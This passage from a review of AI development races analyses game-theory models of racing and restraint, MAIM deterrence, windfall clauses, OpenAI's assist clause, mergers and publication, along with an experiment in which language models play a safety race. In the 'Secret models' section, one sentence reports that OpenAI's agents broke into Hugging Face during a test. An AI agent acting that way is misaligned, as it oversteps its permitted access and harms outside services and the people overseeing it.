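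The experiment's rules also gave followers a reason to be reckless. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose earned more by playing unsafe and risked nothing. A real AI developer that fell behind would still suffer from a disaster, including one it caused itself. But Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held even if a disaster harmed only the state responsible, so the experiment is still relevant even though its risk was private. It is reasonable evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but only weak evidence that falling behind causes it.

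### The same race with language models

Han and Domingos then helped repeat the experiment with AI players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

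The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 responded mostly to the maximum risk, playing unsafe almost every time when it was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. That is close to what Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts, and very different from how people played.

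In races with three to five players, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made them 84% to 87% of the time in every position. Both results changed when the researchers gave the models a personality. Telling a model to accept more risk raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

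It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Larger models may do better. Still, the experiment is better evidence of how the models respond to instructions than of how AI agents would behave if a company put them in charge of a real project.

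### Stopping the leader

A follower that can't win, and doesn't want to gamble on safety, might try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments would do this to any country that tried to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect devastating retaliation. Their argument can be broken into four premises:

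1. If one country alone had superintelligence, it would threaten the survival of every other country.
2. Rival governments would recognise the threat in time.
3. They would be able and willing to sabotage the project.
4. The leading country would expect this and hold back.

Under the first premise, a country could use a superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or lose control of one and destroy them by accident. Rivals would therefore have a reason to intervene whether or not they thought the leader's safety work was good enough. The premise is weaker if nuclear weapons would still protect them, or if they expected to catch up within months and so had little reason to risk a war.

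The second premise depends on spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most AI companies because their security is so weak. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that rivals could miss the danger if progress were too fast, whereas very slow progress might never give anyone a decisive lead. A sudden breakthrough is therefore the hardest case for MAIM, because the leader could gain its advantage before anyone had time to react.

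Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating responses to a rival that pulls ahead, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. They expect the milder responses to be enough. Building a data centre underground would shield it from some attacks, but could take three to five times as long as building on the surface. Whether a state would carry out such attacks is harder to predict than whether it could. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

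Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND challenge the fourth premise. They argue that a country may as well try, because if a rival sabotages its project, it loses only what it would have lost by stopping the project itself. The objection is strong if sabotage does no other damage. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a country and the project costs 10. If sabotage only ruins the project, the country should go ahead unless it thinks the sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. If the attack would also do 50 worth of damage elsewhere, that threshold falls to 60%.

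In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat of attack would be useful even if it did not stop the project. The leader would have to spend money and time on protecting itself, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

Delaney estimates the odds for a similar argument, in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. The individual numbers are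 guesses, but the calculation shows how an argument can look plausible at every step and still probably make a wrong prediction.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that spies might miss a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and cause a needless attack. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are truly dangerous, and that an intelligence agency correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its warnings will be wrong.

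Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce such mistakes through inspections, including some by AI systems that could check a data centre without revealing its secrets. They think the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to allow them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections. This is a serious problem before any inspections exist, but it would matter less once both sides had agreed to some.

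Even with perfect information, governments would have to decide what justifies an attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully automated AI research as the trigger for sabotage. But automation increases gradually. A company could give its AI systems slightly more of the work each month, and no single month's increase would seem to justify a war. MIRI also warns that this trigger comes so late that rivals would have almost no time to respond.

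Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because a country can easily avoid blacking out another country's power grid, whereas AI developers approach automated research by improving their ordinary products. A government would struggle to stay well clear of automated research without giving up much of its AI industry.

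The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence might slow AI development, but warns that deterrence would become very unstable if AI projects became able to resist cyberattacks, because only the threat of missiles would then remain. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early.

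Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, agreed steps and clear communication would make a panicked attack less likely. They are right that a frightened government might attack whether or not it had a doctrine for it. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would remove one current restraint on such attacks.

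Under MAIM, countries would also leave their AI projects partly exposed to sabotage. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists several policies, including building data centres in remote places and not trying to keep out the most capable state hackers. Those hackers could then steal a model instead of sabotaging it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that security strong enough to stop a superpower would take years to build and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. However, companies such as Anthropic are tightening their security.

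Several critics would keep the aim of stability but change the means. MIRI would put the trigger much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, which would make cheating easier to catch, but the earlier trigger would also delay many of AI's benefits. Two RAND proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also centre their plan on resilience. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival or to take safety risks to catch up.

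## Making first place worth less

A follower has little reason to gamble if it would lose little by coming second. Several proposals therefore try to narrow the gap between winning and losing. How much they could achieve depends on how much of the rush comes from the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the prize from the other reasons to rush.

### Three reasons to hurry

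Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three equally capable companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A disaster at one company wipes out all three. If there is no disaster, one company wins a commercial prize on top of its value without the prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning.

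In this model, a slower company knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems. Gan calls the net benefit of delay the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard. Hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a total hazard of 12%, which means about an 11% chance of disaster.

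A racing company accepts another month of delay only if

value of a month ≥ r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. The prize's share of everything the companies have at stake is π, and κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps a company win it. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, π at one half and κ at 0.075:

| Reason to hurry | Term | Percentage points a month |
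|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 |
| Harm that falls on others | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total for a racing company | | 8.25 |

A month's delay lowers a single company's expected payoff by 0.25% through impatience and by another 2.5% through worse odds of winning, or 2.75% altogether. But the company ignores how its caution benefits the other two, so it counts only a third of the month's value. That value must therefore reach three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody's odds change, so a month's delay is worthwhile if its value exceeds 0.25%.

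If the chance of disaster is 75%, a racing company will accept a month of delay only if the same delay by all three companies would bring the chance below about 73%. But under a common rule, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
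| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% in the first row and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the value of κ that produces this split. The 7.5 points are therefore the amount of competition needed to explain an assumed speed, and nobody has measured them. The other rows are the model's results. The common rule looks extreme because it almost stops capability research. Takeoff still finishes within six years because the companies' computing power doubles every six months.

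Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each company instead begins by counting all the harm its own research does, while still competing for the prize, the chance of disaster falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large.

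The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous:

| Assumed chance of disaster when racing | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the improvement, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In this model, the prize explains a large part of the rush, though not always most of it. Shrinking the prize can help even if some of it remains. If it made up a quarter of what the companies had at stake instead of half, they would spend 8% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 49%. Raising the share of safety research from 5% to 25% at every company lowers the chance of disaster only to 54%, because the companies respond by racing harder.

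One company acting alone achieves little. If it cut its capability research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster would fall to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that would come from binding all three companies.

The model doesn't include breakthroughs. Each company sets its research share once and keeps it, so none can pull ahead by surprise or react to a rival that does. Each remedy has to be assessed separately to see whether it would still work after a breakthrough.

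### Sharing extraordinary profits

Under a Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to donate much of any future profits so large that only a fundamental advance in AI could produce them. Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, as the online reference entry *Windfall Clause* records. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed rates that rise like those of an income tax, with profits measured against the value of everything the world produces in a year:

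| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, for a total of just under 10% of its profits. The expected cost of signing today is much lower, because such profits are unlikely. They put it at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning that much. Their stated assumptions give a figure closer to $1 billion, but a company with any real prospect of earning trillions could still afford that.

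They wanted mainly to spread the benefits of AI and to support people who lost their jobs to it. Bova and colleagues then added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and found that it could also make the race safer. It works by reducing enmity, the cost of losing compared with the cost of a disaster. If every company pledges a share τ (tau) of the prize, enmity is multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

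where d is the fraction of the money's value that a company feels it loses when the money goes to good causes. If d is 0.2, the company values a donated dollar at 80 cents.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 1 chooses a safety level of 30%. If all the companies pledged half the prize, enmity would fall to 0.56 and the leader's safety would rise to 54%. A pledge of about 74% would make the race completely safe. The leader would keep only a quarter of the prize, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.30 to 0.85 because it would no longer be likely to cause a disaster. A pledge of 10%, roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues' rates would take from a $5 trillion profit, would raise safety only to 33%, so a clause mild enough to cost companies almost nothing would barely slow them down.

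A company that signed alone might lose investors to rivals that had promised nothing. To solve this, Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Some critics would prefer governments to tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better, but point out that a clause doesn't need a political majority and could send money across borders.

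Making the winner pay is harder. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of how English courts would treat the contract, concludes that breaking the promise would probably be cheaper for a successful company than keeping it. The post suggests pledging a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, and that the resulting concentration of power could make the race worse. Having an independent body distribute the money would answer much of this objection, but that body could not share out military or political power, so the clause does little about a race for world domination.

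OpenAI's cap on profits came close to a windfall clause. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company, OpenAI limited Microsoft's share of future profits to 100 times that investment. Investors who put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as a loan unless OpenAI dropped such caps, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. OpenAI needed the capital, and it dropped the cap long before there was any windfall to share, under a new structure agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

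A breakthrough would make a windfall clause even harder to sustain. In Bova and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as enmity already chooses complete safety, so the clause costs it money and gives it nothing. If the leader abandoned its pledge, safety would not suffer as long as the lead lasted. But if rivals caught up within months, the pressure to cut corners would return after the pledge was gone. Bova and colleagues also warn that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

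An arrangement to share the winnings is more likely to last if the shares change hands before anyone has won. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of the company under its new structure, so it would benefit from a windfall without anyone having to keep a promise. But one company's arrangement does not bind its rivals, and a quarter is far less than the share pledged to make the example safe.

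### Promising to help the winner

OpenAI's 2018 charter warned that the late stages of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

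Such a promise could do more than a windfall clause, because it removes a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose closest rival drops out only has to stay ahead of the third team, and if all its rivals drop out it can be completely safe. The leader would also gain the second team's researchers and computing power.

The promise has largely disappeared from OpenAI's public plans. Euronews (2026) pointed out that *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it. The document says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a shared pause or joint research, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

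Even the original promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that the company had not shown that Astra met the charter's definition. If Brockman is right, the promise has lapsed, because no rival can now reach AGI before OpenAI. Otherwise, two or three companies might pass the two-year test at the same time, and the charter doesn't say which should stop.

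A very large breakthrough by a rival would make OpenAI's promise easier to keep, since a company with little chance of winning gives up little by dropping out. After a small one, OpenAI would still have a good chance of catching up, and its investors would have strong reason to argue that the rival was not careful enough to deserve help. If OpenAI made the breakthrough itself, its promise would do nothing, and only a similar promise from its competitors would make the race safer. If many companies made such a promise, they might also hurry to pass the two-year test first and get everyone else's help.

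### Combining projects

If the competitors became a single organisation, there would be no first place to compete for. In Gan's model, two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability and have a 53% chance of disaster. The chance rises to 75% with three companies and 81% with four or five. With only one company, the last two terms of the formula disappear, and the company behaves as if it were under a common rule.

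These results assume that each company keeps the computing power it started with and that the danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of companies. Gan also tested a version in which each additional company adds its own danger. In that version, companies don't always race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case from one company to five. A real merger would also combine the companies' chips. In Gan's model, three times the computing power makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so a merged company would have to choose to leave much of its new capacity unused.

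The leading American companies have begun to cooperate without merging. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans for a standards body without government oversight, which the three hoped to launch by early 2027. Shared standards could improve safety, but each company would still gain as much from being first. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't reduce that gain either.

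Competition law makes closer ties difficult. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Anthropic proposed a limited exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety, while Lehane said companies didn't need one. Fakty's *OpenAI, Anthropic та Google об’єднують зусилля задля безпеки ШІ* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that large companies may use safety as an excuse to keep out new competitors. A merger of the leading developers would face much stronger suspicion of this kind. It would also concentrate power over AI in very few hands. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, argues that competition helps to prevent such concentration.

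An international project could give each member government a share of the control as well as the profits. It would also address the rivalry between countries, which a merger of American companies would not. But its members would have to agree on who could use the system and for what, and protect it from theft in several countries. They would also have to be sure that no member was secretly running its own project.

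The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which failed. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already trying to build its own, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The two sides distrusted each other for many other reasons, but the American lead made the problem worse, because the United States did not want to give it up early and the Soviet Union did not want to accept controls while it was behind.

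A breakthrough creates the same difficulty, because equal shares look unfair to the country that pulls ahead. Suppose three countries compete for a prize worth 90, and a breakthrough gives one of them an 80% chance of winning. If racing carries a 75% chance of disaster, the leader can expect 18 from going alone (80% of 90, times the 25% chance of avoiding disaster). A third of the prize in a joint project with a 6% chance of disaster is worth about 28, so the leader should still join. If racing carries only a 25% chance of disaster and the joint project 4%, going alone is worth 54, and the leader should demand more than 60% of the prize to join. A joint project can therefore survive a breakthrough if the leader thinks racing is dangerous enough, or if the others offer it a larger share. Countries would find it easier to agree before anyone is ahead, but one that later took the lead could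 still leave.

### Publishing advances

Companies could also stay separate and publish what they discover. In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability research immediately, the race would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No company could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, which removes the other pressure to race. A company deciding whether to do more research would be deciding for the whole industry, and would weigh the full danger against its own impatience.

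The result holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. If they published six months late, a discovery would give the company that made it a six-month head start. With Gan's value of κ, a company six months ahead of two tied rivals would win the prize 44% of the time instead of 33%. Research that a company kept entirely private would be worth even more to it. The model shows what would happen if everyone published, but gives no reason to expect that they would.

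Bostrom took a much less favourable view of openness in 2017. He argued that sharing methods and code would bring more developers close to the front, leaving the leader no time to stop and make its system safe. If the final safety work took six months, a developer that did it might lose the lead to a less careful one. The leader would also find it hard to use any precaution that made its system slower or less capable. With enough competitors near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

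Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly about the last step. Gan assumes that nobody can ever get ahead, while Bostrom assumes that developers can share most of their work and still race to finish first. Bostrom's assumption is more realistic, and it makes partial openness look dangerous. Partial openness brings the competitors level but still leaves a prize for finishing first, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know they are level take no precautions.

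Gan's model leaves out other drawbacks of publication. Criminals can use published research, and a company that releases a model's weights can't take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for it. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would stop racing one another but would help Chinese rivals that still had reason to hurry. Publishing safety techniques is much less risky, and Bostrom thought it clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers would still compete, but a careless one could become safer with little effort.

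Bostrom thought openness could ease a race, because developers who expected to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. But they would have to believe that the winner would keep publishing to the end, and a developer can stop publishing at any time. OpenAI's 2018 charter already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the company to publish less. In 2026, Anthropic had a good safety reason to withhold METR's most informative findings, but withholding them also protected its lead.

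## When rivals would slow down in their own interest

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By July many in the industry thought that progress might soon call for a slowdown but that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

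In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with the Davos exchange and examine what makes coordination hard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a month later, they work out when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

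Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms advance at full speed forever. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level at the threshold both advance at speed g, so neither crosses it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, time is measured in years and the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, they move at half speed and their profits grow at 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate but brings the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.5, each firm prefers racing and can secure at least the racing payoff by moving at full speed, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace would last.

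Now suppose a firm is at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. If the firm races too, its profits grow at 1. If it slows to half speed, its own progress adds only 1 and its rival's takes away 1, so its profits stop growing. Slowing down therefore reduces profit growth by 1.0 instead of 0.5, and is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.0.

In general, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α:

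| Speed of safety progress | Only racing is stable | Racing and pacing are both stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| g = 0.9 | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

"Stable" means that neither firm can gain if it alone departs from the pattern. A hazard of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 1.0 means about 63%. Firms accept such high risks in this example because racing multiplies their profits by 2.7 every year. If α and β were a tenth as large, the limits for g = 0.5 would fall to 0.05 and 0.1.

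Firms have more reason to pace when safety progresses faster, because they give up less by waiting for it. If safety advances at nine tenths of the firms' top speed (g = 0.9), a pacing firm gives up a tenth of its speed. With a hazard of 0.3, two firms would pace in that case but race if safety advanced at half their top speed.

Faster safety progress makes waiting less of a sacrifice, but it also makes racing less dangerous if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because racing firms then pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh find that the first effect matters more, provided the hazard doesn't rise more and more steeply. Still, if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as capability.

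The model treats g as given, so the firms can't speed up safety work by moving staff to it. Both firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is, which real developers don't. Two real firms that both mean to stay below the threshold could therefore still accuse each other of crossing it.

### When one firm slows down alone

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, yet they can get stuck racing. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and the leader, at the threshold, is 0.1 ahead, or about five weeks of work at full speed. With the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, the leader's choices are worth the following, as a multiple of its current yearly profit:

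| What the leader does | What the follower does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.357 |
| Paces until the follower catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.346 |
| Paces | Catches up, then paces | 0.370 |

Whether slowing down is the leader's best or worst choice depends entirely on what the follower does after catching up. If the follower always races, a leader that slows down gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. Once it has been overtaken, its restraint no longer reduces the hazard, which depends only on the firm in front.

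The argument that a rival will race anyway treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* objects that a country's decision to race affects how likely its adversary is to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model supports this objection. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slowed down when one company cut its research, though by much less.

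A promise to slow down is hard to make convincing, because rivals know that a company can reverse it the next day. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat can replace trust. Each firm paces as long as the other has always paced, and races forever after any breach. Where racing is stable, this threat is credible, and it can keep both firms pacing whenever pacing is worth more to them than racing, provided each firm can see a breach.

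### Secret models

AI companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag, during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly goes from speed g to full speed, which is 1, gains a lead of 1 − g for each unit of time it stays hidden. If g is 0.5 and the lag is four months, the firm is ahead by two months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the first firm keeps its lead.

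With the same values as before, these are the longest lags at which pacing remains stable:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above that, the longest lag at which pacing works depends heavily on the discount rate. A rate of 3 means extreme impatience, since a dollar of profit a year from now is worth only about 5 cents today. At a rate of 1.5, the longest workable lag for a hazard of 0.8 rises from four months to nearly ten. Lags of this length are realistic, judging by the unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic.

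The assumption that an internal model is harmless is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If secret models are dangerous from the start, a firm that fears disaster is less tempted to cheat, but if it does, it also puts its rival in danger without the rival knowing.

Secrecy therefore makes restraint harder in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the rivals use the information differently. In the older model, each team chooses its precautions once, so it can use information only to judge when cutting corners would be to its advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so each needs to know whether the other is still keeping its side of the bargain. Openness is therefore valuable when rivals would keep an agreement if they could detect a breach,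 but risky when they have no prospect of reaching one. An outside evaluator who reports on internal models would shorten the lag.

Faster detection can still backfire if the firms distrust each other deeply. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and the danger disappears once both firms have stopped. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. In their main example, suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

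| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Both race forever |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise race until it saw a stop |

The sooner a firm can learn that its rival has stopped, the less it loses by racing until then. If both firms wait for the other to stop, neither does. A firm gains by stopping first only when news travels even faster, because a willing rival will then soon follow. In this example, the problem disappears once each firm thinks there is at least a 12% chance that its rival would stop. That threshold is low mainly because safety is so valuable in the example. Two firms that stop together get more than eight times what they would get from racing forever.

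### Two models of states

Governments might also restrain themselves. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control could make a moratorium on superintelligence serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A loss of control harms both states by an amount C. σ (sigma) measures how much luck affects the result.

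With two equally capable states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Mutual pausing is stable if C is above about 1.6, meaning that the gap between losing and disaster is more than about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. If C is above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between these values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.

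Restraint gets easier if winning matters less or luck matters more. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, because racing then improves a state's odds less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. If both states "pause", the winner still builds it, but with full precautions. The model is therefore better evidence that states might accept strict safety standards than that they would accept a ban.

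Abraham and colleagues, whose model for RAND produced the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt tables near the start, make different assumptions:

| | Moratorium model | RAND model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Capability, speed and luck decide who wins | Even odds at the same pace, and fixed, worse odds (x) for a country that alone holds back |
| Winner's advantage | W, at most 1 | A − B, of any size |
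| Shared risk | A 15% chance of losing control if the winner raced | A fixed cost, c, if either country accelerates |
| Mutual restraint is stable | C above 1.6, for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 | c above (0.5 − x)(A − B) |
| Restraint pays against a racing rival | C above 8.9 | Never |

The last row follows from how each model treats shared risk. In the moratorium model, a careful state may still win, and its victory would be safe. In the RAND model, a rival that accelerates already creates all of the risk, so the size of that risk doesn't affect the other state's choice.

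*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that the risk of catastrophe cancels out of the decision about when to deploy because it appears in every player's payoff, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. This reasoning is sound if a rival would create the same danger when a player delays, but it doesn't apply if the delay prompts the rival to wait too, or if the careful player might win safely.

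Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from their AI in the meantime. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a shared cost of 1, suppose two patient countries earn 1 each per round, two accelerating ones earn 0.5 each, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. If each country threatens to accelerate forever once the other does, patience is stable as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in any round. Above 50%, the threat is too weak because the game will probably end before the punishment begins.

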